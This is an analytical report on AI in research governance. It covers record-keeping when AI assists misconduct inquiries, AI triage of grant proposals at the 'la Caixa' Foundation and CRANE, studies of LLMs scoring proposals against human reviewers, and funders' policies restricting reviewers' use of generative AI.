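The committee can make the task easier by first listing the records that should exist, such as a scan for every blot and weight records for all ten mice. The program then only has to compare this list with the inventory. A good starting point is the Office of Research Integrity's statement that, ideally, a reviewer should be able to trace a questioned figure back to its source data.

The program may report a file as missing because it can't read a microscope manufacturer's format. An entry should therefore say "not found in the inventory" until someone has asked the IT department and the respondent about the file. Changing the entry to "destroyed" would be serious, since deliberate destruction can itself be evidence of misconduct.

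### Keeping a log

For each AI run, the university should log the product and version, the date, the prompt, the files the program could search, its output, and the name of the person who checked it. If the respondent later complains that a search missed her note to the technician, the log would show whether the wording of the search caused the omission. It would also help explain why a newer version gives a different answer.

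Whether the log belongs in the institutional record is unclear. The record includes material the institution generated and then considered or relied on, except draft reports. A timeline that members used would presumably qualify, but the prompts used to produce it might not. Ankura reports that the August 2026 guidance on generative AI doesn't specify which AI-generated materials institutions should retain.

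For federal agencies, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how to apply the legal definition of a federal record to AI inputs, outputs and audit trails. The guidance doesn't bind universities, but they lose little by keeping the log with the rest of the case file.

### Confidentiality and the respondent's access

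During a proceeding, the university must limit disclosure of the names of respondents, complainants and witnesses, as far as possible, to people who need to know them. The Office of Research Integrity's *Confidentiality* (2026) lets the university decide who those people are, and gives journals, co-authors and ethics review boards as examples, but doesn't mention software suppliers. The university would therefore have to justify sending the file to an outside AI company, and would find it very hard to justify pasting interviews into a public chatbot. Medical privacy law may also apply if the records identify patients. The safest arrangement is to run the model on the university's own computers. The next best is a contract that bars the supplier from keeping the data or training on it.

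Under the UK template, anyone seeking outside advice should anonymise the information as far as possible. The template doesn't specify whether this applies to AI services, but the reason for the rule seems to apply equally to them. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection because anyone in the field might recognise the experiment. The codes may also make the program more likely to confuse two people in the timeline.

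The respondent needs access to the same material. Under the US rule, the university must, where appropriate, give her copies of the secured research records or reasonable supervised access to them. Some universities promise more. Ohio State University, for example, gives respondents access to all evidence, including transcripts of any witness interviews. Access to the files alone may not help much, because the respondent has 30 days to comment on the draft report and would have to read 400 items a day to get through all 12,000. If the committee has a searchable index and a timeline, she should get them too, with any redactions needed to protect witnesses and patients. If confidentiality prevents her from using the search program herself, staff could run her searches and add them to the log.

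## AI pre-screening of grant proposals

Pre-screening, or triage, removes some proposals from a competition before any specialist reviews them. Funders routinely do this with late or ineligible applications, but a few now use AI to pick out proposals that seem unlikely to win. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, asks two people to check each proposal that its software flags. In 2026 CRANE, a British research network, used AI to reject half of its applications before anyone had read them. After protests, it agreed to redo the review.

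### Why funders want to review fewer proposals

Grant applications have risen much faster than funding. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years, while the number of grants it funded halved. Together, these changes cut an average applicant's chance of success by more than 70%. ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* reports that the European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60% more than a year earlier, and expects to fund about 373.

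AI probably explains part of the growth in grant applications. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* gives increases ranging from 14% for a British Academy fellowship to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The institute's director, James Wilsdon, points out that the sharp rises began soon after the launch of ChatGPT. But the European Research Council had also opened its Starting Grants to more people. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, also notes that tight budgets put researchers under more pressure to win the grants that remain.

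Mari Moora, vice-rector for research at the University of Tartu in Estonia, told ERR News that she had to review far more applications than before on a European Research Council panel. She suspected that AI had largely written many of them, and found that these were dull and had few original ideas. If a funder can remove such proposals with little effort, reviewers can spend more time on the close decisions. Applicants with little chance also get an answer sooner and can take the project elsewhere.

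The argument is strongest for small grants, where a few days of several experts' time can cost a sizeable fraction of the award. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, whose grants run to €500,000 or more, selection costs only about 3% of the programme's funding.

### How the "la Caixa" filter works

Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the foundation's scheme in detail in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They work for the foundation and its software suppliers, but they are frank about the scheme's problems. The programme funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal and attracts 500 to 700 applications a year. About 200 outside reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8, roughly 80 applicants are interviewed, and around one in 20 gets a grant.

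The filter consists of three small language models, each of which reads the proposal separately. Two are versions of BioLinkBERT and the third is BioELECTRA, and all three had prior training on biomedical text. The foundation then trained them on the full text of proposals from earlier calls, together with the reviewers' scores. Science|Business described the system as generative AI, but it doesn't write reviews. It sorts each proposal into one of three classes, which for the 2023 call were:

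- bottom, for an expected score below 5.54;
- intermediate, for 5.54 to 6.19;
- top, for anything above 6.19.

The software flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. This rule protects applicants less than it may seem to, because the models learned from the same proposals and scores. In a 2022 trial with 546 proposals, at least one model flagged 216, at least two flagged 160, and all three flagged 116. The models flagged an average of 164 proposals each, so if they had agreed only by chance, all three would have flagged about 15 of the same proposals. They respond to similar features, which could reflect real weaknesses in the proposals or an error the models share.

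Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to ordinary peer review. The foundation relies on this step to comply with EU limits on decisions made solely by machine.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Restored by people | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper |
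| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The 2025 figures come from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The readers restored 26% of flagged proposals in the trial, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025, so they don't automatically approve the software's recommendations.

The readers know that the software has flagged the proposals they are reading, and at a workshop after the trial they worried that this would influence them. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The foundation replied that wrongly restoring a weak proposal does little harm compared with discarding a good one, and that it encourages readers to restore a proposal when in doubt. It also argued that hiding the flag would defeat the purpose, because the readers would then have to do a full review.

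Some of the readers also questioned whether the scheme saves enough work to be worthwhile. In 2025 it required 244 quick readings (two for each flagged proposal) and spared the outside reviewers 76 proposals, about 11% of the total. The foundation accepts that the saving is modest, but thinks the method could save more in larger programmes. It has not been able to extend the filter to its own innovation programme, because that programme had too few past proposals and its criteria varied too much.

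### One lost grant in the 2022 trial

The 2022 trial is the best evidence on the filter's mistakes because it did not affect the competition. All 546 proposals went through ordinary review, and the foundation compared the results afterwards. The readers looked at the 216 proposals that at least one model had flagged and 13 that none had, and they knew the set included both kinds.

The readers agreed to discard two proposals that later won funding. The software had flagged one of them. The other was among the 13 unflagged proposals, so the readers alone made that mistake, though in normal operation they would never have seen the proposal. Both projects differed greatly from what usually succeeds in the programme. Outside reviewers had mixed opinions of the flagged one because they thought its impact was too local, but it passed the interview.

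If the filter had been in use, it would have removed 86 proposals, one of which went on to win a grant. Removing 86 proposals at random would have rejected about four winners. One case is too few for a firm estimate, though. The 95% confidence interval for the share of would-be winners among such removals runs from almost zero to about 6%, and the upper end is no lower than the programme's usual success rate.

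Other results from the trial are more favourable to the software and suggest that its flags predict how the foundation's reviewers will judge a proposal. None of the 30 restored proposals reached an interview, although about 15% of all proposals did. If the 30 had been typical, four or five would have reached one, and the chance of none doing so would have been under 1%. In 2023 one of the 35 restored proposals reached an interview, but it didn't get a grant.

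The trial is less reassuring about the human check. The readers restored 30 proposals, none of which won funding, and confirmed the removal of the one that did. With such small numbers this may have been chance, but the trial gives no evidence that a quick second look rescues proposals that would win funding.

Even funding is an uncertain sign of a proposal's quality. In the 2020 round, applicants' rankings moved by an average of 3.8 places out of 12 between the outside reviews and the interviews. The filter may therefore remove some proposals that the interview panel would have rated much higher than the reviewers did. The harm to science might be small, since the number of grants is limited and another applicant would get the money, but the applicant who was removed would still have lost a grant.

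### How a prediction becomes a standard

The foundation's outside reviewers assess the quality of the project, its methods, its potential impact and the team's abilities. The foundation told its readers at the workshop that the software has no evaluation criteria and relies only on statistical similarities with earlier proposals and their scores. The software can therefore pick up anything in the text that tended to go with a low score, including a badly planned experiment or an unfashionable subject.

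Suppose the biologist who wants to study how a gut bacterium breaks down a heart drug applies to a funder with a filter like this one. Only a few earlier proposals dealt with gut bacteria, and the heart specialists who reviewed them gave low marks. The models might flag the new proposal because of its subject, even if its experiments are much better than those in the earlier proposals. The prediction of a low mark could well be right, since heart specialists might mark it down again.

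But once the funder rejects the proposal because of the prediction, it is using resemblance to past successes as a standard. The biologist couldn't have known about this standard because it isn't in the call, and no committee decided that it was a good one. If a heart specialist on a panel objects to gut bacteria, another member can ask why and argue back. The funder might also have decided since the last round that it wants more work on bacteria, but the models would keep reproducing the old preference until enough new scores had accumulated to change it.

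The cut-off has a similar problem. A proposal that scores 5.5 out of 8 may describe sound research that has little chance when only one applicant in 20 succeeds. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that the thresholds may shift slightly each year as the technical team retrains the models. That is a reasonable way to tune a classifier, but a committee should decide how good a proposal must be to deserve a full review.

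The foundation's charts show a "quality score" for each proposal, which is 1 minus the probability that the proposal belongs in the bottom class. The score is a forecast of how past reviewers would have scored the text, but the label presents it as a measurement of the research. To explain a flag, the software recalculates the score with each section of the proposal left out in turn. In one example, the score went up when the software omitted the section on ethical and social issues. An applicant who saw that chart might decide to write less about ethics, which is surely not what the foundation wants.

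Human reviewers also learn from the past, and panels have their own habits. The foundation checked its earlier evaluations for bias, including by gender and geography, and found no evidence that reviewers had been systematically unfair. It also removed applicants' personal and institutional details from the training data. These precautions are sensible, but they don't address a preference for familiar kinds of research. The human check may not address it either, because the foundation chooses readers who know what kinds of projects usually get funded. These readers may well reject the same unusual proposals as the software. In the 2022 trial, they did so with the flagged project that went on to win a grant.

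Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe how a preference for well-studied subjects can sustain itself without any software. They imagine one researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, and another who wants to study a widely used English-language system. The second already has data and preliminary results, so a panel could reasonably call that project more feasible. If panels keep making this choice, the small language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. A model trained on those panels' scores would probably learn to flag proposals like the first, and the panels would then no longer see them.

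Retraining could make this worse. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect future versions to learn from proposals that the filter has already removed, which would count as examples of the bottom group even though no outside reviewer scored them. If the software wrongly flags an unusual kind of project and two readers go along with it, the next version's training data will include another example that appears to confirm the mistake. The foundation relies on its readers to curate this data. Training only on fully reviewed proposals would be safer, although the data would then include fewer of the weakest ones.

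### CRANE's triage in 2026

CRANE, the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment, is a much smaller funder led by the University of Oxford. It has £6 million in funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. Its June 2026 call offered about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project, according to ThreatCluster's *CRANE Launches Funding Call for Cybersecurity Research Projects* (2026). CRANE's *Call for Proposals* (2026) relaxed the usual eligibility rules so that early-career researchers could apply.

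*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that academics learned in September that an AI tool had rejected half of the proposals before any person read them. They protested, and UKRI drew some of the criticism. In early October, CRANE promised to reassess every application, according to *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

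Awkwardly, CRANE's (2026) slides for applicants to the call had listed "avoiding automation bias and maintaining human control" among its example research topics. No person had assessed the proposals from half of CRANE's applicants, so the problem with the triage wasn't, strictly speaking, automation bias, which requires a person who reads the machine's output and trusts it too much.

This also limits what an applicant can learn from a rejection. A funder can send an AI-written explanation of a proposal's weaknesses, but if nobody at the funder has read the proposal, they don't know whether the explanation is true. If it wrongly says that the risk assessment is missing, the applicant would be the first person to check.

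The share of proposals removed also matters. The "la Caixa" models flagged about a fifth of proposals, and people restored around a third of those. Rejecting half of all proposals removes many average ones along with the weak ones, and the differences between average proposals are the hardest for anyone to judge. If CRANE chose half to match its reviewers' capacity, then whether a proposal advanced also depended on who else had applied. This is normal in a funding competition, but experts usually make the comparison.

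UKRI's own plans are more cautious. It said in *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* that it would test a first triage by its own staff, who could reject some applications without outside review. It plans to test AI assessment at first only on past applications, comparing the AI's conclusions with the decisions that people made. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised in the same statement to keep expert human judgement "at the heart of every decision". A network that UKRI funds had already let software reject live applications, so the promise will mean little to applicants unless UKRI also applies it to the bodies that distribute its money.

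Confidentiality is a separate worry, because a proposal contains unpublished ideas and, in cybersecurity, might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Moora raised the general problem when the Estonian Research Council announced plans to test AI on funding applications. According to ERR News' *Prorector*, she asked whether the council would process the proposals on its own systems or an outside company's, and under what safeguards. She also asked how an applicant could challenge a decision that AI had influenced, given that human reviewers must declare conflicts of interest and answer for their assessments. A funder could answer the first question in the call for proposals, so that applicants who object could leave out sensitive details or apply elsewhere.

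### Finding mistakes among rejected proposals

Reviewers notice a weak proposal that a filter lets through and give it a low score, but normally nobody finds out when the filter removes a strong one. The applicant may suspect a mistake but has no review to point to. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, describing the process at the "la Caixa" Foundation in 2024, wrote that their major point of concern was that applicants could not contest a removal once the two readers had confirmed it, or use the readers' comments to resubmit. They recommended an appeal procedure.

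An appeal would help applicants whose proposals the readers had plainly misread. But appeals would be a poor measure of how often the filter makes mistakes, because confident applicants are more likely to appeal and no applicant fully knows how their proposal was judged.

The foundation can't learn much from the outcomes of its live rounds. In 2023, proposals flagged by only one or two models went to ordinary review. Only one reached an interview and none won a grant, which suggests that the cut-off is not too strict. But the proposals the foundation removed have no scores, so the outcomes would not reveal a repeat of the 2022 mistake.

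The foundation could fix this by sending a random sample of the removed proposals to ordinary review each year, without telling the reviewers which they are. Ten proposals would use about an eighth of the saving in 2025. Proposals that would have won grants are probably too rare to show up often in such a small sample, so the foundation should look at the scores. If after five years none of the 50 sampled proposals had scored above the bottom class, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all removed proposals would have done so. The sampled proposals should still be eligible for grants.

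CRANE's second review could provide a similar test, largely by accident. Suppose it makes 12 awards. If the AI triage was no better than chance, about six should go to applicants it had rejected, and the probability of two or fewer would be only about 2%. Even a small call could therefore show whether the triage had any value, if the new reviewers don't know which proposals the software rejected and CRANE publishes the count. If two awards did come from the rejected half, the triage would have done much better than chance but would still have denied two researchers their grants.

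All these tests, like UKRI's retrospective trial, compare software with the judgement of current reviewers. They can show that software disagrees with a panel but can't identify a good project that both would reject. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite a warning that close agreement with human reviewers may only mean that an algorithm has copied their biases. A funder could look for shared mistakes by tracking some rejected projects that were funded elsewhere. That would take years, and it would miss every project that was never carried out.

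## Language models as grant reviewers, and the rules funders set

The "la Caixa" Foundation trained its filter on years of its own proposals and scores. A funder without such an archive can instead give a general-purpose LLM a proposal and the assessment criteria, and ask for a score. In published tests, fairly small models agreed with human reviewers on how to rank proposals a little less than the reviewers agreed with each other, and missed most of the flaws that researchers had planted.

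Most funders forbid reviewers to put proposals into an LLM. Some of these rules are meant to protect confidentiality, which funders could also do by running a model on their own computers. Others exist because the funder wants a person to judge the proposal, and better data security doesn't meet that requirement.

### A test on 2,267 British proposals

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on 2,267 proposals from four open calls held in 2023 by two UKRI councils, the Economic and Social Research Council and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). All six models were open-weight, so a funder can download them and run them on its own machines. UKRI kept the proposals in a secure environment with no internet access, and its technical staff installed the models there.

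The prompts contained UKRI's published criteria. Because an LLM may score the same text differently each time, the researchers submitted each proposal up to ten times per model, with small changes in wording, and averaged the scores. They compared these averages with two sets of human scores. Outside reviewers had given each proposal a whole number from 1 to 6. Members of the funding panels had given shortlisted proposals a score from 0 to 10 before they met. The researchers couldn't get the final scores that the panels agreed on.

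The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, gave marks that were too high and too similar to use directly. In one EPSRC call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. The researchers therefore compared rankings, using Spearman's correlation. For n proposals without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a proposal's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

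| Compared with | Gemma 3 27B | Another person in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average of the reviewers | 0.26 | no figure |
| One panel member | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Average of the panel members | 0.17 | no figure |

The model's 0.26 correlation with the average reviewer score is lower than we would expect from another human reviewer. If reviewers correlate at 0.24 with each other, one more reviewer should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of three others. The 0.26 and 0.24 are not directly comparable because averaging cancels out some of each reviewer's quirks, so almost any sensible score will match an average better than it matches one person.

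The panel figures should also be read with caution. Panel members, unlike the model, saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably explains some of their agreement. The model also had only the vision and approach sections of each proposal, although the criteria covered the team, costs and ethics too. It might have done better with the full text.

Thelwall and colleagues also report that using Gemma's scores to choose the better of two proposals would match the reviewers' average between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

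### Which funded proposals a cut would remove

A correlation measures agreement across a whole ranking, but a funder that uses a model to reject weak proposals relies only on the bottom of the ranking. Suppose a panel ranks ten proposals and funds the top two, A and B. Two programs rank the same proposals, and the funder considers using one to cut the lowest-scored fifth before review.

| Proposal | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
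|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Program 1's rank | 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Program 2's rank | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Both programs have a correlation of 0.26 with the panel. Program 1 would cut B and J, so B would lose its grant. Program 2 would cut I and J, and no funded proposal would be lost, even though it ranks the panel's eighth choice first. A funder that knows only the correlation can't tell which program it has.

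With more proposals, one can at least estimate the average loss. Suppose a funder would give grants to the 20 proposals out of 100 with the best average review scores. If those scores follow a bell curve and the model's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with them, cutting the fifth of proposals that the model scored lowest would remove about two of the 20 winners, compared with four for a random cut.

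UKRI receives 16,000 applications a year, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). If a fifth of them would have won grants, losing two in 20 of those winners to the same cut would deny awards to more than 300 applicants each year.

The correlation also can't show whether the projects funded instead would be better or worse, because the reviewers may be wrong.

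### Swedish fellowships from 1994

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had six LLMs score 142 older applications for medical research fellowships in Sweden, where the public has a right to see official records. They first translated the Swedish texts into English and removed personal details. Each model scored each application five times, using the original scales of 0 to 4 for the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence.

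The average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.22. The highest, 0.33, came from Gemma 3 27B when it was given only the title and summary. Its correlation was 0.24 when it was given the full text. The extra text didn't appear to help, though the sample is too small to show that it made the model worse. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses" rather than meaningful evaluations. A model may, for example, have learned which topics and methods experts tend to like. That can be enough to predict a score, but not to detect that an experiment lacks a control group if the summary doesn't mention one.

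Two panels had scored 26 of the applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62. With so few applications, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.32 to 0.81.

In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used the same applications in a well-known study of sex bias, which found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. The LLMs in the new test saw no personal details. If the panels did mark women down, ignoring sex would have lowered the models' correlation with the panels' scores. A retrospective test therefore penalises a model for correcting reviewers' mistakes as much as for making its own.

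### Flaws planted in six proposals

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, deliberately damaged six real EPSRC proposals from one computer science department to test whether a language model would detect the damage. They devised 42 changes, such as inflating the budget, removing a key team member, shortening the timetable or deleting the explanations of acronyms.

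The reviewing model was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers tried three arrangements:

- the model read the whole proposal at once;
- it reviewed related groups of sections separately;
- it played five reviewers with different priorities, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, and then combined their reviews.

Three other LLMs judged whether each review had criticised the planted flaw, and a person checked a sample of 50 judgements.

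Overall, the reviews caught 21.2% of the flaws. Reviewing by section worked best, with an average detection score of 0.29, where 1 means catching every flaw. The other two arrangements both scored 0.17, so the panel of simulated reviewers used much more computing without improving accuracy.

The model was best at spotting mismatches between the proposal and the funding call, scoring 0.41. But the researchers created these mismatches by editing the call, and they suspect the model spotted them because its training data included many similar calls. The model scored only 0.06 on flaws in clarity, which human reviewers often raise, and it never flagged an unexplained acronym. LLMs are good at working out what unclear text probably means, which makes them poor at noticing that a reader might struggle with it.

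The scores were also unstable. When the model read the whole proposal at once, only about 14% of the variation in its scores reflected differences between proposals, and most of the rest was noise between runs. Reviewing section by section raised the figure to 50%. A funder could reduce the noise by averaging many runs, as Thelwall and colleagues did, but if the model scored a proposal only once, the applicant could lose a grant by chance.

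The model's comments were better than its scores. People who had reviewed for EPSRC judged most of the comments valid, and the comments rarely contradicted those of the human reviewers. Many concerned compliance, such as data protection law or environmental sustainability, where human reviewers usually just noted that the plans were adequate. Such comments might be useful to applicants before they submit, but do little to help a panel decide whether a project is worth funding.

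The test was small, and the researchers didn't report giving the damaged proposals to human reviewers, so it's unclear how many of the flaws they would have caught.

All three studies used models that are small by current standards, largely because confidential proposals had to stay on secure machines. Stronger models may well do better. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) describes a study in which Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of draft papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Three former journal editors looked at ten pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of their judgements. GPT-5.5 judged all the pairs and chose the AI review every time.

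This result is striking, particularly because King runs the service that paid for the human reviews and had hoped to justify them. But the study compared only ten pairs, and an LLM may give higher ratings to writing in the style of other LLMs. The study also covered papers rather than proposals, and the judges rated how good the reviews were, not whether their scores would pick the right projects. King and Worthington warn that AI tends towards conventional ideas and could make science more uniform. That would be a bigger problem for a funder looking for new ideas than for an author who wants comments on a draft.

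### Human reviewers disagree with one another

The best argument for using LLMs anyway is that human reviewers are inconsistent too. Reviewers' scores for the 2,267 British proposals correlated at only 0.24 with each other. Thelwall and colleagues cite an earlier study of about 4,000 social science proposals that found a correlation of 0.2, and Sandström and Thelwall put the usual range for American and European funders at 0.2 to 0.4.

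The Croatian Science Foundation asks reviewers whose scores differ a lot to try to reconcile them, but srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte* reports that the foundation's appeals commission found average scores still six or more points apart in some cases. One low mark on a single criterion, as in 5, 5 and 2, could also get a project rejected. The commission wanted the foundation to bring in another reviewer in such cases.

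Averaging several reviewers helps, but less than one might hope. If single reviewers correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers should correlate at

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

With r = 0.24 and three reviewers in each group, R is 0.49. If a funder picked the top 20 of 100 proposals on the advice of three reviewers, then repeated the selection with three new reviewers, only eight or nine of the original 20 would be picked again, under the same bell-curve assumption as before.

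This makes the model look much less bad. Cutting the fifth of applications it scored lowest would remove about two of the 20 winners, but cutting a single human reviewer's lowest fifth would remove nearly as many. Replacing one of three reviewers with the model would also make the average score only slightly less reliable. The average of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.70 with the collective verdict of a very large number of reviewers, compared with about 0.66 for two reviewers and the model, and 0.62 for two reviewers alone.

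Thelwall and colleagues suggest that an LLM might replace one reviewer at the first stage, or provide a second opinion when human reviewers may be biased. They think funders might even let it decide alone in exceptional cases, such as emergency funding or grants so small that expert review would cost too much. These are reasonable proposals for a funder that can't find enough reviewers. Sandström and Thelwall were told that researchers turn down nine out of ten of UKRI's review requests.

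However, the calculation assumes that reviewers make different mistakes, and a funder that uses one model for every review can't assume this. If a human reviewer dislikes research on gut bacteria, the biologist from the earlier sections may get someone else next time, but a model that underrates such research will do so for every proposal on it in every round. Switching to another model may not help much, because the LLMs in the Swedish test agreed with each other (0.34) more than with the experts (0.22).

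Some disagreement among human reviewers is also useful. Drawing on earlier research, Sandström and Thelwall attribute much of it to reviewers giving different weight to originality, feasibility and the applicant's record. A panel can debate these differences, but it cannot debate a score with the model that produced it. Applicants can also write text to raise a model's score without improving the research.

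Poor agreement among reviewers is an argument for changing peer review, but not necessarily for using AI. Doubling the number of reviewers from three to six would raise R from 0.49 to 0.65, though it would also double the reviewing work. Some funders choose by lottery among proposals that pass a quality threshold. UKRI has tried having applicants review each other's proposals, and Times Higher Education reports that this cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%.

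### Rules for reviewers since 2023

In June 2023, *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* banned NIH reviewers from using LLMs to analyse applications or write critiques of them. NIH's reason was confidentiality. An AI tool needs detailed information from an application to write a critique, and nobody can guarantee where the tool will send or store that information. The ban is broader than this reason requires, since it makes no exception for a model that runs on a secure computer. Reviewers and advisory council members must sign an agreement to comply. NIH restated the ban in 2025, in *Apply Responsibly*.

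The US National Science Foundation (NSF) chose a narrower rule, which bars reviewers from uploading proposals to "non-approved" tools, as quoted in the University of Rochester's *Notice to research community* (2023). NSF could therefore allow a secure model by approving it. In its own *Notice to Research Community* (2023), NSF explained that it cannot protect information disclosed to an outside AI service.

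In September 2023, a group of major UK funders issued a joint statement on generative AI. Cancer Research UK (2023) warned at the time that using it in peer review could compromise confidentiality and undermine trust. In the original text, reproduced by the University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute, the funders told reviewers not to put applications into generative AI tools or use them to develop their critiques. Another reason they gave was that they choose reviewers for their expertise and "value their unique perspectives".

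The group revised the statement in June 2026. The new version, Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, bars reviewers from putting confidential applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews. It drops the separate ban on using the tools, although the list of revisions describes the remaining rule as a reiteration. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to tidy up their own notes would have broken the 2023 rules but perhaps not the 2026 ones. Individual funders may still be stricter.

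The revision also covers the funders' own conduct for the first time. They may process applications with AI tools that have enterprise-level data protection, but not with public versions. They declare they "do not use generative AI tools to make funding decisions". The statement doesn't define a funding decision, but if rejecting a proposal before review counts as one, a signatory couldn't run a triage like CRANE's.

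UKRI, which signed both versions, also has its own, more detailed policy. *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets reviewers and panel members use generative AI only to refine their language. They may not enter any part of the application into a tool, or ask the tool to understand, summarise or evaluate it. They also may not speculate in their assessment about whether the applicant used AI.

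Australia's two main research funders, the Australian Research Council and the National Health and Medical Research Council, adopted a similar position in April 2026. Assessors may use AI only for grammar, spelling, formatting and readability, according to *ARC releases updated policy on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In their joint statement, the funders say that responsibility, expert judgement and decisions should remain with people (Australian Research Council, 2026).

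### What a secure model would solve

The rules look alike, but a secure model run by the funder would satisfy only some of the reasons behind them.

| Rule | Main reason | Would a secure model answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, 2023 | Confidentiality | Yes, though the ban would still apply |
| NSF, 2023 | Confidentiality | Yes, if NSF approved the model |
| UK reviewers, 2023 and 2026 | Confidentiality and reviewers' expertise | Only the first part |
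| UKRI reviewers | Confidentiality and reviewers' judgement | Only the first part |
| Australian assessors, 2026 | Human responsibility and judgement | No |
| UK funders' own decisions, 2026 | Human oversight | No |

Such a model is already practical. Thelwall and colleagues ran one inside UKRI's secure environment, and Thorne and colleagues ran one on isolated machines. In both cases the institution knew which model it was running and where the proposals were.

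It is harder to give individual reviewers the same freedom. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains why the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* doesn't exempt private or local models from its ban. The journal cannot check which model a reviewer used, and even in a private system, a manuscript could influence what the tool later produces for the reviewer's own research. A funder that wanted reviewers to use AI could provide the model and clear its memory after each review, which would avoid the first problem and limit the second.

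Responsibility for a review is a separate issue from confidentiality. Suppose a microbiologist runs the biologist's proposal through a model on the funder's own server and submits the resulting critique unchanged. No confidential idea has leaked, but the funder asked for a microbiologist's opinion and didn't get one. If the critique says that the bacterium won't grow in the laboratory, the microbiologist may be unable to defend that claim when the panel questions it.

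Thelwall and colleagues point out that UKRI largely leaves the outcome of its competitions to the academics who review and rank proposals. If a model did some of that work, responsibility would shift towards the funding councils, which would have to monitor the model for bias and other unintended effects. Commercial models could also reflect their makers' political priorities, which matters for research on sensitive subjects.

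In March 2026, DORA, an organisation that campaigns for fairer research assessment, brought together more than 40 representatives of funders. Most of the funders prohibited AI in scientific triage, and most told reviewers not to put applications into AI systems, mainly because of confidentiality. But the German Research Foundation (DFG) and some others were considering guidance on how reviewers could use AI safely.

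The funders at DORA's meetings mostly relied on trust to enforce their rules. The Croatian appeals commission, which had complained about the uneven scores, also said it justifiably suspected that some reviewers had used AI to write their reviews. It would struggle to prove this, for the same reasons that AI-text detectors are weak evidence in misconduct cases. A funder might do better to ask a reviewer to explain the critique.

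### The advice to UKRI and its planned trial

In late 2025, UKRI received advice it had commissioned on using AI to evaluate proposals and programmes. Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, concluded that AI can make administrative work such as pre-screening and classifying applications more efficient. They advised against using AI for peer review or final funding decisions. They also described the evidence as sparse and mostly from outside research funding.

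The advice is sensible, but "pre-screening" can include both administrative checks, such as whether a budget is within the limit, and predictions that reviewers will dislike a proposal, as the "la Caixa" filter makes. Such predictions are much closer to peer review, even if they happen before any reviewer is involved. A funder could therefore follow the advice as worded and still let a model judge scientific quality.

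*Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook that the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) developed with 13 funders on three continents, is for funders that want to use AI, including those that have only begun to consider it. It offers practical, non-binding guidance on planning experiments and on building and assessing AI tools within a funder's procedures. DORA has drawn on the handbook for its own guide.

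UKRI's next step is a trial on past applications, announced in September 2026. It is under pressure to work faster and wants to cut the median time for applicant-led proposals from 195 days to 90, as part of a wider target to halve processing times by 2031. Salmon reports that UKRI's chief executive told MPs the organisation had "gulped" when he set the target.

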